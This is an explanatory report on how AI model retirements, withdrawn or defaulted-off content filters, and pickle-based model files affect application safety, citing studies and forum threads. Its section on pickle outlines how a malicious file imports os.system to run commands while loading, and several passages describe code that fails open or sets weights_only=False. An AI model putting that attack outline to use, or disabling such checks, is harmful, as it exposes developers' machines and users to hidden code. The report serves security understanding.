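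The notice period for Gemini 2.0 Flash is uncertain. Kim writes that Google doesn't publish announcement dates, and that in early March it postponed this shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026. However, Google's changelog dates the announcement to 18 February, with the 1 June shutdown already set, which would mean 103 days' notice. When Kim added Google to the regression, assuming a full year's notice for its stable models, the effect weakened from −1.36 to −0.95. Using 103 days instead would probably weaken it further, since fewer than half of these commits were late.

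Developers made 23 to 29 commits a week to move off Gemini 2.0 Flash from February to July, with no jump after the shutdown. But in the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many such commits as in a typical week beforehand. Short, firm deadlines evidently concentrate the repairs just after the shutdown.

A year's firm notice probably leads more developers to switch in time, but there is little evidence that six months works much better than two. A fairer test would compare long and short notice from the same provider. Anthropic's retirements would allow this, because it gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 and 189 for Claude 3 Opus before settling on about 60. However, the study doesn't report what share of developers switched late from either model.

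### Why a model version is only a stand-in

Changing models usually changes an application's protections somewhat, because much of what a model will refuse to do comes from its training. OpenAI cites safety as one reason it retires models: "As we launch safer and more capable models, we regularly retire older models." Anthropic's page has similar wording.

Both companies have other motives. In the email that announced the October 2026 shutdown, OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number, so it has to retire old ones to make room for new ones. A shutdown date alone is therefore not evidence that the provider considers the old model unsafe.

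A provider may also withdraw a model from its own product long before integrators lose access to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and OpenAI (2026) said at the time that nothing would change in the API. Fortune (2026) reported that an earlier version of GPT-4o had been criticized for excessive agreeableness, and that its successor, GPT-5.2, had extra guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage users from forming social relationships with it. Integrators can keep using two versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, until 14 January 2027, 11 months after the model was removed from ChatGPT. These may not be the versions that were criticized.

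Replacing the model doesn't by itself update the SDK or add optional safety parameters, as in the example of the tenants' chatbot. Developers also may not notice if the new model is more permissive. Only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's data mention an evaluation or regression suite, which would compare the new model's answers with the old one's. A migration date marks at most when an application began to run a new model's defaults. OpenAI's shutdown of its text-moderation models in October 2025 is a closer test because the retired models were the safeguard.

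### What providers promise now

| Provider | Minimum notice | A recent example | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised and image models, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: 92 days | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | They fail with a "not found" error |
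| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for previews; for stable models, an earliest possible shutdown date | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days | They fail, or Google sends them to a newer model |

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The notice period is about half what its policy promises, and OpenAI doesn't cite a safety or compliance concern that would allow a shorter one. Programs can now read a model's shutdown date from an optional field in the API, so developers no longer have to rely on an email.

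Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model. An older version of its policy, *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that each model would stay available for at least a year after launch. The current page also lists a date before which Anthropic won't retire each model, which for its newest models is a year after release. Anthropic emails customers who use a deprecated model through its own API. It tells customers on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, and Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for the versions they manage.

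Developers can easily mistake Google's earliest possible shutdown dates for planned ones. On the discussion site Hacker News, mijoharas took 17 June 2026 to be the shutdown date of Gemini 2.5 Pro until another commenter pointed out that it was only the earliest possible date. The model remained available through the Gemini API until the end of November. On Google's developer forum, a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* confirms the two-week minimum for previews. Google has not always met that minimum: Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 11 days, according to the changelog's dates.

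When Google retires a Gemini model, it may reroute requests to a newer one, which can keep an application running. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, at the newer model's price. Some requests may still fail because the newer model no longer accepts certain settings. Google can also reroute requests without notice. On 8 October 2026, it announced that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released on 13 August, were already going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud has a separate retirement schedule, and requests for a retired model there typically return an error, according to Google's documentation.

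Rerouting ends the old model's behaviour on a fixed day whether or not the integrator acts, much as a hosted change does. The application then runs a model that its developers may never have tested, with whatever protections that model has. A late commit that only writes the newer model's name into the code after a rerouting does not change the application's behaviour, so Kim's measure would be a poor indicator of exposure in these cases.

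### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced its largest shutdown. On 23 October it would retire GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano, o1, o1-pro, o3-mini, o4-mini, the first version of GPT-4o and an image model. It would also remove fine-tuned versions of several of them. Kim matched 1,206 commits to retirements that had not yet taken effect, including these, and left those commits out of the timing results.

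The announcement contained mistakes. *Deprecation notice* records that the email included text-embedding-3-small, a model for comparing texts, which OpenAI was not retiring. It also gave an October date for gpt-4-1106-preview, which had already shut down in March. And it listed gpt-4-turbo without the dated version behind that name, so developers using the dated name couldn't tell whether they were affected.

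The shutdown went ahead on the planned day. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), a report for the Brazilian site BIT magazine, confirmed it four days later and advised developers to check third-party automation platforms too, because the model's name can be stored in a settings field there. The report gives no count of failed applications, and nobody appears to have published one since.

Complaints on the OpenAI Developer Forum in the following weeks were mostly about the next round of shutdowns. In one thread, from 30 October, a user objected that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were ending "without required notice". No thread title up to mid-November mentioned a failure caused by the October shutdown. This is only weak evidence that the change went smoothly, because a developer whose application returns a "not found" error can often fix it without asking anyone. If the repairs follow the pattern in Kim's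 data, nearly half of the late repairs will come after 23 January 2027.

Developers with fine-tuned models probably had the most work. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, so they can't simply train a replacement there. Since 2 July 2026, organisations that haven't recently used a fine-tuned model have been unable to create one, and the remaining customers will lose the option on 6 January 2027. One forum user planned to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models instead. In the earlier retirements Kim studied, only 8% of migrations switched to another provider.

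Even developers who migrate on time may soon have to migrate again. When OpenAI retired its image models DALL·E 2 and 3 in May 2026, it recommended three replacements. It scheduled gpt-image-1 for shutdown on 23 October, gpt-image-1-mini for 1 December, and gpt-image-2 for 10 February 2027, so every developer who followed the recommendation will have to migrate again within nine months.

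## What happens when a hosted content filter is replaced, withdrawn or turned off by default?

When a provider shuts down a hosted content filter, applications that still call it get an error, and their own code determines whether text goes through unchecked. OpenAI replaced its moderation models this way in 2025. Google is closing another widely used filter, Perspective API, at the end of 2026 without a successor. Google also turned Gemini's adjustable filters off by default for newer models, so some applications lost a filter by upgrading. Unlike the chat model retirements in Kim's study, all three changes concern safety settings themselves. Nobody appears to have published a count of the applications affected.

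### A better filter under a new name

OpenAI's Moderation API, launched in 2022, is a free service that checks text for harmful content. A program sends it a user's comment or a chatbot's reply and gets back a score from 0 to 1 for each category, such as harassment or self-harm, and an overall verdict on whether the text is flagged. The service doesn't block anything, so the application has to act on the verdict.

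On 26 September 2024, OpenAI released omni-moderation to succeed text-moderation in its Moderation API. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model scored 42% higher than the old one in a test of 40 languages and improved in 98% of them. The biggest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). In Spanish, Chinese and seven other languages, the new model did better than the old one did in English.

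The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags. The curve shows how precision changes with recall as the flagging threshold moves, and a perfect model scores 1. The 42% refers to this score, so it doesn't mean that omni-moderation catches 42% more harmful text. OpenAI ran the test itself, on its own examples.

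The new model can check images in six categories. It also has two categories that text-moderation lacked, both for advice on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift.

Existing applications didn't get any of this automatically. Many had specified the model as `text-moderation-latest`, which sounds as if it always points to the newest model. The automation company Workato still tells its customers, in Workato's *OpenAI*, that OpenAI upgrades this model over time. But OpenAI released the new model as `omni-moderation-latest`, and the older name never pointed to it.

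Leaving the model unspecified didn't get integrators the new model at first either. In the launch thread on OpenAI's forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a user found that requests without a model name still returned the old model's scores, although the API reference listed omni-moderation as the default. Another forum post, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, compares the two models on the prompt "Which artist could help with a murder?" With no model specified, the request went to text-moderation, which did not flag the prompt. Omni-moderation flagged it for violence and both new categories.

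OpenAI deprecated text-moderation on 28 April 2025, 214 days after releasing a better model, and shut it down 182 days later, on 27 October. An application could therefore keep running the weaker filter for up to 396 days after OpenAI released the replacement.

Developers who did switch had to check their own thresholds. In the launch thread's example, the harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, but the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. An application that blocked graphic violence above 0.4 would have stopped blocking that text after the upgrade. OpenAI had recalibrated the scores to match the probability that a text breaks its policies, so old and new scores weren't directly comparable. OpenAI expected thresholds to carry over more easily to later models, but its current guide still warns that they may need recalibrating.

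### Applications that kept the old name

Drupal is free software for building and editing websites. Its add-on module OpenAI / ChatGPT Integration includes a tool that, according to Drupal, checks content for moderation violations during editing. On 4 December 2025, 38 days after OpenAI shut down its text-moderation model, a developer posted a 439-byte patch to replace it with omni-moderation. The developer had tested the patch on a site that relied on the check.

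Five months later, Drupal's issue list still showed the problem as "Active", with no activity since the day of the patch. By then omni-moderation had been available for 19 months. The list also included a report, more than two years old, about a settings file that named another deprecated OpenAI model. The module evidently needed someone to accept fixes more than it needed new patches. Site owners could apply the patch themselves, so the list doesn't show how many sites still had the problem.

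In June 2026, eight months after the shutdown, *Moderation*, part of the manual for the Java framework Spring AI, also still gave the old name, `text-moderation-latest`, as the default. The manual for version 2.0 gives `omni-moderation-latest`. If the manuals match the code, an application on the earlier version that never set a model has been requesting one that no longer exists. Its developers can set the new name themselves or make the major upgrade to version 2.0.

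Anyone who copied the example in Drupal's developer guide, *Moderation Call*, in September 2026 would have requested the retired model, which OpenAI had shut down 11 months earlier. But documentation often lags behind the software it describes, so it is weaker evidence than an application's code.

### Fail open and fail closed

Suppose a website checks its visitors' comments with text-moderation, and nobody has updated the code since the shutdown:

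1. A visitor submits a comment, and the website sends the text to OpenAI before publishing it.
2. OpenAI returns an error because the model no longer exists, so the website has no verdict.
3. The website's error-handling code runs.
4. If the website fails open, it publishes the comment unchecked. If it fails closed, it rejects the comment or holds it for a person to review.

Developers can decide, without realising it, whether comments are published or blocked when the filter fails. If the code starts with `flagged = False` and changes this only when a verdict arrives, an error leaves the comment unflagged and the website publishes it. If the code publishes only after receiving an explicit "not flagged", the same error blocks every comment.

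Failing open can be reasonable during a short outage, when a website might let through a few unchecked comments before normal checks resume. After a permanent shutdown, the website publishes everything unchecked until someone edits the code, which leaves visitors with less protection than the outdated filter gave them.

Users usually complain quickly when a website fails closed, but a website that fails open looks normal. Failing open is a more serious version of the silent failures that Kim found after model shutdowns, because the missing component is the safety check. A developer who reads the logs may also mistake the model's retirement for a permissions problem. In a forum thread called *No access to text-moderation-007*, a request for the old model returned the code "model_not_found" with a message that the project didn't have access to it.

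Applications can now get moderation scores from OpenAI in the same request that generates a response. If the moderation step fails, the model still generates a response, but the moderation field can contain an error instead of scores. An application that checks only for a "flagged" verdict won't find one and may show the response. OpenAI's sample code stops with an error in this case, so applications that copy it will withhold the response. But if an application displays the response word by word, the scores arrive only after the text is complete, when the user may already have read it.

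The issue about Drupal's older module doesn't record whether the module let content through or blocked it when the request failed.

### A filter that stopped the application

There is more evidence about a second Drupal module, OpenAI Provider. Drupal says 11,258 sites reported using it in August 2026. The module sends text prompts to the moderation service first, unless the site's developers have turned this off. A user called mindbet opened an issue reporting that flagged paragraphs had interrupted a bulk upload and that the interface didn't show which ones.

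The check also caused trouble for a company whose OpenAI account allowed only certain models, because the moderation model was not among them. marcus_johansson, who created the module, wrote that the module needed to keep working in such cases and that people might not know it turned moderation on by default. The proposed fix was to warn administrators when they save the settings, so that they could either get access to omni-moderation or run a command to switch moderation off. marcus_johansson called switching it off very bad practice, because OpenAI can ban accounts that do so.

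dudeweb reported another failure after moving a website to a new server. The moderation service's response didn't have the structure the software expected, and the site could no longer create content that used the module's automation. Here the software failed closed, though apparently because of a crash and not because anyone had designed it to.

dudeweb then posted a rewrite of the code, apparently suggested by ChatGPT, and said it seemed to work. The rewrite still stopped when OpenAI returned an error. If the response had an unexpected structure, however, it logged a warning and let the prompt through, and a comment in the code described this as "fail-open, NOT fail-hard". If OpenAI ever changed the structure of its responses, a site with this rewrite could stop checking prompts altogether, with only a log entry to show for it.

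Another user fixed the same error by updating the client library, which left the check intact. When a safety check breaks an application, developers are under pressure to get it running again, and weakening the check can be quicker than finding the outdated component.

### Perspective API closes without a successor

Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered free since 2017, scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb built it into their comment systems.

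Google will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's shift to other challenges. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits after February 2026. It offers no direct migration support, although it notes that Perspective has inspired other tools. In October 2026, Google's page on Gemini's safety settings still directed developers to Perspective as an example of a product that contributes to safety.

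Users of Drupal's older module only had to change a model's name, but Perspective's users have to choose another filter, set new thresholds and check that it works in their languages.

The forum software Discourse has an official Perspective plugin, which can ask people to reconsider a toxic post before they submit it and can flag published posts for moderators. Discourse suggests thresholds of about 0.85 for the warning and 0.9 for the flag. It now recommends its own AI plugin, which uses a language model to assess posts and lets each forum adapt the assessment to its community. The AI plugin is more flexible, but a toxicity threshold of 0.9 doesn't translate into instructions for a language model.

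One forum owner replied that Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer good enough for their community and that Perspective was their only toxicity tool, adding "it's okay I'll think about it later". The Perspective plugin warns and flags but doesn't block posts. If its requests fail in January, posts will probably appear as usual and moderators will stop receiving automatic flags.

Many researchers also depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers about it or using it, and sorted 223 of them by purpose:

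| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with other toxicity or hate-speech detectors | 83 |
| Testing the output of language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Removing toxic text from training data | 29 |

They argue that researchers should build and govern their own measurement tools instead of relying on a company's. One reason is that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a full record of changes. In a 2023 study they cite, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A website with a fixed threshold might likewise have started flagging fewer comments without any change to its code. Integrators may not know that a hosted model has changed, or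 whether it now flags more or less.

The paper also lists weaknesses in the filter. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omitted, so it would have missed abuse later in a long comment. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. It also flagged African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content disproportionately. Some websites that install a replacement may therefore end up with a better filter.

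Hartmann and colleagues don't consider OpenAI's moderation service a suitable successor. Like Perspective, it is free and controlled by one company, and OpenAI can change the model behind `omni-moderation-latest`. It has not done so quickly. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), published in June, still describes the September 2024 version and states that this dated version is available through the API, which partly answers the objection. But OpenAI can shut down a dated version too, so integrators who specify one still depend on the company.

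The fact sheet also reports that the filter performs better on some categories than others. On public test data, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment. Some of the difference may come from how common each category is in the test data. A publisher worried about threats in its comments would need to test the filter on its own examples.

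Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model's versions for each language, the instructions it gave to the people who labelled the training data, and the remaining score data. They also suggest that Jigsaw fund a successor or hand the project to another organisation, as happened with Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began at Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Meanwhile, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to compare future tools with Perspective, but it can't score new comments, so it is little use to a website that needs a working filter.

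### Gemini's filters go from on to Off

Google has changed the default for Gemini's adjustable filters at least twice, each time making it less restrictive. These filters estimate how likely a text is to be harmful and block it if the probability reaches a threshold, which developers can set separately for each category of harm.

| Date of documentation | Default if the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|
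| July 2024 | "Block some": blocks medium or high probability of harm |
| November 2025 | "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for others, with exceptions for election-related content |
| October 2026 | "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and later |

Suppose a developer built a chatbot on Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 and set no thresholds. The filter blocked replies with a medium probability of being harassment. The developer later changed the model name in the code to Gemini 2.5 Flash and left the rest alone. The same replies would now reach the user, although the newer model may be less likely to write them. Few developers would discover the difference by testing, since the commit messages in Kim's study rarely mentioned an evaluation.

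Setting a filter to "Off" can also disable an application's own safeguards if they rely on the filter's harm scores. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the Google Cloud version of the service, "Block none" lets every response through but still returns those scores, while "Off" does not return them.

Google Cloud doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released, so an integrator who wants an improved filter has to change models. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, the filter is off unless the integrator turns it on. The Google Cloud page gives "Off" as the default in its explanation of the thresholds, but its instructions for sending a request still label the old medium threshold as the default. A developer who read only those instructions would wrongly expect the filter to be on.

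The built-in protections against severe harms stay on regardless, and on Google Cloud the fixed filters also block sensitive personal information.

Google justifies the new default by saying that its newer models are inherently safe and that their normal behaviour covers most uses. In 2024, it similarly described the medium threshold as suitable for most uses and told developers to change it only if their application consistently needed something else. An integrator who followed Google's advice both times would have had the filter on in 2024 and off in 2026.

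### Does a better-trained model need the filter?

There is a reasonable case for turning the filters off. A filter can only block a response after the model has written it, whereas training can lead the model to write a safer one. Filters also block harmless text. Google's example is video game dialogue, where a developer may want to allow more content that the filter rates as dangerous. If the model rarely produces harmful text, most of what a filter blocks may be harmless, and users get errors for little benefit.

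The argument for keeping a separate filter is that it can catch some of the model's mistakes. Google warns on its Cloud page that its models can still generate harmful responses, especially when someone explicitly asks for them. A filter is most useful against users trying to get round the model's training. A homework app for children would have more reason to keep one than a tool for professional novelists.

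Whether an upgrade makes an application safer depends on how much the model improved and how much the old filter caught. Let *h* be the share of responses that are harmful before filtering and *c* the share of those that the old filter blocked. The new default lets through less harmful text if:

*h(new) < h(old) × (1 − c)*

For example, suppose the old model wrote harmful text in 2% of its responses to a set of difficult prompts, and the filter caught 70% of those responses. Users would have seen harmful text in 0.6% of responses. If the new model writes harmful text in 0.5% of responses and has no filter, the upgrade is a slight improvement. If the new model's rate is 0.8%, users see more harmful text than before, even though the model writes it less than half as often. In either case, turning on a filter that caught 70% would reduce the rate users see, to 0.15% or 0.24%.

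These numbers are invented, and Google's documentation doesn't include the real ones. An integrator could estimate them by running the same prompts through the old model with its filter and the new model without one, and also counting the harmless responses the filter blocks.

A newer version can therefore be less protective in some respects. A survey that counted every move from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.5 as adopting a safer version would include applications that had lost a filter. Researchers would have to check each application's code for thresholds to identify these cases, because applications that had always set their own thresholds would have kept their filters.

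## Did safer ways of loading model files displace the unsafe one?

Safer ways of loading model files have become normal for new models, but many older models still use the unsafe one. Pickle files, PyTorch's default format for saving models, can run hidden code when a program loads them. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, about 9% of the popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 contained pickle files. Owners of older models usually kept their pickle files, even after adding a safer copy. PyTorch has restricted pickle files by default since January 2025, but some libraries switch the restriction off because their models won't load with it.

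These figures are about protective formats and settings themselves, but most describe what publishers offer or what source code requests. Few show which file a running application loads.

### Why loading a file can run code

A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Programs store these numbers in arrays called tensors. To share a model, a developer writes it to a file, and others rebuild it from that file. Pickle is Python's built-in tool for both steps.

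A pickle file is a list of instructions, which a simple interpreter inside Python follows one at a time. The instructions can import almost any Python function and call it. This lets pickle save and rebuild nearly any object, but it also makes an attack easy:

1. An instruction in the file imports a function such as `os.system`, which runs commands on the computer.
2. The next instructions supply a command, for example one that sends the developer's passwords to the attacker.
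3. Another instruction calls the function with that command.
4. The rest of the file rebuilds the model as usual, so the developer may not notice anything.

A malicious pickle file can run code while it loads, before anyone has used the model. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites cases on Hugging Face in which such files stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

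Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to remove this risk. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header lists details such as each tensor's name and data type, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a file can't make the loader run code.

A safetensors file therefore can't contain the model's architecture, which determines how the weights are used. A program that loads the file has to get the architecture from a library or from code that the model's author supplies. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.7%). Anyone who runs this code has to trust its author, even if the weights are in safetensors.

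PyTorch's `weights_only` setting still reads pickle files but uses a stricter interpreter. According to PyTorch, this interpreter calls only the functions needed to rebuild plain tensors and some other basic types, and it can't import anything else while loading. If a file references another function, loading stops with an error.

Safetensors protects users only if someone publishes a new file and the application loads it. With `weights_only`, an integrator can load the existing file more safely without waiting for the publisher.

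### Most owners ignored the conversion tool

Hugging Face also built a tool that converts a PyTorch model to safetensors and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can merge, close or ignore. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so an owner may receive a proposal from a stranger.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,032 repositories created before safetensors came out and last modified in 2024. In these repositories, 418 commits added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of those commits merged a pull request from the tool. One person, who also contributed to safetensors, made the first three additions six days after the format's release. Few owners added a file without the tool, and most who did waited until after November 2023.

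The sample probably overstates how common conversion was among older repositories. It includes only repositories last changed in 2024, and merging a pull request counts as a change, so repositories that accepted a conversion that year were more likely to be included. The tool made 131 conversions on 27 March 2024 alone, about a third of the total. Casey and colleagues suspect that a new version of the tool prompted these, but found no direct evidence.

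After the conversions, 394 repositories (98.7%) still had their old PyTorch file. Owners may have a good reason to keep it, since deleting it would break any application that requests that file by name. But while the file remains, such an application keeps loading pickle, and its developers get no signal that a safer file exists. The two files can also stop matching if the owner updates only one. Casey and colleagues recommend deleting the old file.

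Across a wider set of 35,094 repositories, owners had merged only 13.9% of the tool's pull requests, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Of the requests from Hugging Face staff, 93% were merged, while 84.3% of those from other people were still open.

It is hard to say why most owners didn't respond, because only 27 pull requests had two or more comments from people. In these, developers mostly wanted to check that the converted model still worked. Some reported corrupted files, files that wouldn't load and worse results than before. One said the converted file behaved like the ordinary model, not the refined version they had expected.

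Another developer questioned why safetensors was necessary. Hugging Face staff replied that an attacker who obtained one employee's login could replace a company's pickle files and reach everyone who used its models. In a separate discussion, a developer said the main attraction of safetensors was faster loading. A model owner who doesn't worry about pickle may still convert for that reason.

In February 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could hijack the conversion service, because it loaded the original PyTorch file to convert it.

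### Pickle files in popular repositories

Kellas and colleagues measured the formats of popular models at ten points from January 2023 to March 2025, identifying each format by its file extension. They counted repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, which grew in number from 2,296 to 16,661.

In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories contained pickle models. According to the paper, 21% of models were available only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. But its count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories would be 27% of the March total, so the 21% may be too low.

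Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion. The second figure doesn't show how many applications loaded pickle, because they could have used either file. Developers whose application depends on a pickle-only repository have no safer file to choose, so they would have to convert the model themselves, find another one or rely on a restricted loader.

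*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower figure for new models. It examined 10,023 repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). Because file extensions can be misleading, the study also used Hugging Face's scan results and, where there were none, tested the files directly. This ruled out 580 of the 10,125 suspected files.

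Kellas and colleagues' 44.9% covers popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues' 9.3% covers only new ones, so the difference doesn't mean that most pickle repositories disappeared in a year. Both results make sense if publishers have mostly stopped using pickle for new models but left their old files online. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on its site and mentions work to make it available within PyTorch.

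Some large companies still publish pickle files. The most popular one Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. Others came from NVIDIA and IBM. These files aren't malicious just because they use the pickle format. Hugging Face's scanner labelled 21 of the 8,859 files with scan results "unsafe" and another 2,998 "caution".

The old format can also spread to new models when developers build on an existing one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed distilbert-student, a text classifier that a security database had flagged for its pickle file. Of 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to safetensors.

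### From an option to the default

PyTorch added `weights_only` as an option in version 1.13, which Kellas and colleagues date to November 2022. Existing applications kept the unrestricted behaviour unless their developers edited each call to `torch.load`, PyTorch's loading function. From version 2.4, PyTorch warned that the default would change.

The new default reached PyTorch's nightly test builds by early November 2024. Most integrators use stable releases, and the first stable release with the new default was version 2.6, on 29 January 2025. Kellas and colleagues date version 2.6 to November 2024, but that is when the nightly builds changed. A study that used their date would overstate every application's migration lag by nearly three months.

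PyTorch (2025) called the change an important security improvement but acknowledged that it would break existing code. On the developer forum, mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change* that files containing only plain tensors would load as before, files that stored a whole model object would fail, and files with other kinds of data might need extra permissions.

Kellas and colleagues tested how many models the restriction would stop. They could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model called a function that the restricted loader doesn't allow. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the blocked functions came from well-known libraries, including numpy, Python's main library for numerical work.

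For the other 85% or so, an integrator could adopt the safer default by upgrading PyTorch, without changing the model file.

### Switching the restriction off

When the restricted loader rejects a file, PyTorch's error message lists two solutions. The first is to rerun the command with `weights_only=False`, which according to the message "will likely succeed" but could let the file run any code. The second is to add the blocked function to an allowlist, which is safer because the loader still blocks other functions. This can take several attempts, because a file may need more than one function. PyTorch has a tool that lists them in advance, but it can miss types that the file creates during loading.

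Some libraries have turned off PyTorch's loading restriction for all their users. The developers of flair, a text analysis library, did this in its loading code because it publishes models that use functions outside PyTorch's default allowlist. Anyone who loads a flair model this way gets the old behaviour, even on a current version of PyTorch. One of these models, which identifies names in English text, has had more than a million downloads.

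The contributor vviitani-amd proposed the same change to fairseq, a Meta library for language and speech models, after one of its models stopped loading on PyTorch 2.6. The proposal added `weights_only=False` so that the code would work "in the same way as previously" on newer versions.

These opt-outs can last longer than a pinned version. An application pinned to PyTorch 2.5 gets the new default when its developers upgrade, but an explicit `weights_only=False` still applies after every later upgrade. A setting inside a library such as flair doesn't appear in the application's own code.

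Integrators can override such a library without editing it. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` makes every call to `torch.load` use the restriction, including calls that turn it off. Flair's models would then fail again unless the developers allowlisted the functions those models need. A second variable restores the old behaviour, but only for calls that don't specify `weights_only`.

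#### When an opt-out is reasonable

PyTorch recommends `weights_only=False` for old files that contain a whole model object. This is sensible if the developers created the file and nobody else could have altered it. They can load it once with the restriction off, save only the weights in a new file, and use the default from then on.

The risk is much greater if an application regularly downloads the latest file from a public repository, because an attacker could take over a trustworthy author's account. This is one of the scenarios Siddiq and colleagues describe. Specifying an exact revision of the file reduces this risk. Internal files aren't always safe either. According to the forum notice about the new default, an intern at ByteDance inserted malicious code into the company's model files.

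A library's maintainers are in a harder position than an application's developers because they can't know where every user's file comes from. Flair's maintainers can vouch for the models they publish, so an allowlist for those models would expose users to less risk than switching off the restriction for everyone.

#### How common are unsafe calls?

Nguyen and colleagues looked for code that loads models flagged in a security database. In 817 repositories, they identified 533 places where code could load a flagged pickle file without protection. In 272 of these, the loading function had no setting to prevent this. In the other 261, the code either omitted an available safeguard or turned it off.

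On PyTorch 2.6 or later, a call that omits `weights_only` gets the restriction automatically, but a call that sets it to False does not. The 261 cases include both kinds, so upgrading would fix only some of them, and the study doesn't count the two kinds separately. It gives an example of code that loads a flagged model with an explicit `weights_only=False`.

Not all flagged models are malicious, and the code may never run. The model mentioned most often in the study is one that Hugging Face uses for testing. The figures show where unsafe loading could happen, but not how many applications an attacker could exploit.

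#### Relying on a scanner instead

Developers who turn the restriction off can still scan a file before loading it. Scanners look for suspicious functions, but harmless models sometimes use the same ones. When Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, it flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%). One of flair's models also triggered a warning. To establish that it was safe, Kellas and colleagues had to read the file's operations and the library's source code, which few integrators would do for each model.

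Researchers have tried to make both approaches more precise. Kellas and colleagues' system, PickleBall, analyses a library's code to work out which functions its models need and allows only those. It loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows how a file uses each function instead of checking only its name. It caught all 92 malicious models in their tests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Attackers have probably had little chance to adapt to either system.

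### Flaws in the restricted loader

Developers who had set `weights_only=True` before version 2.6 were less safe than they probably thought. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run commands despite this setting. It rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6, which also changed the default, and the flaw became public 79 days later.

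Some projects couldn't easily upgrade. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a May 2025 thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user wanted to fix version 2.1.2 without moving to 2.6. The user had tried to copy ten changes from the newer version into the old one (backporting) but was getting a series of errors. The person who replied advised against backporting to such an old version and added that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do in general.

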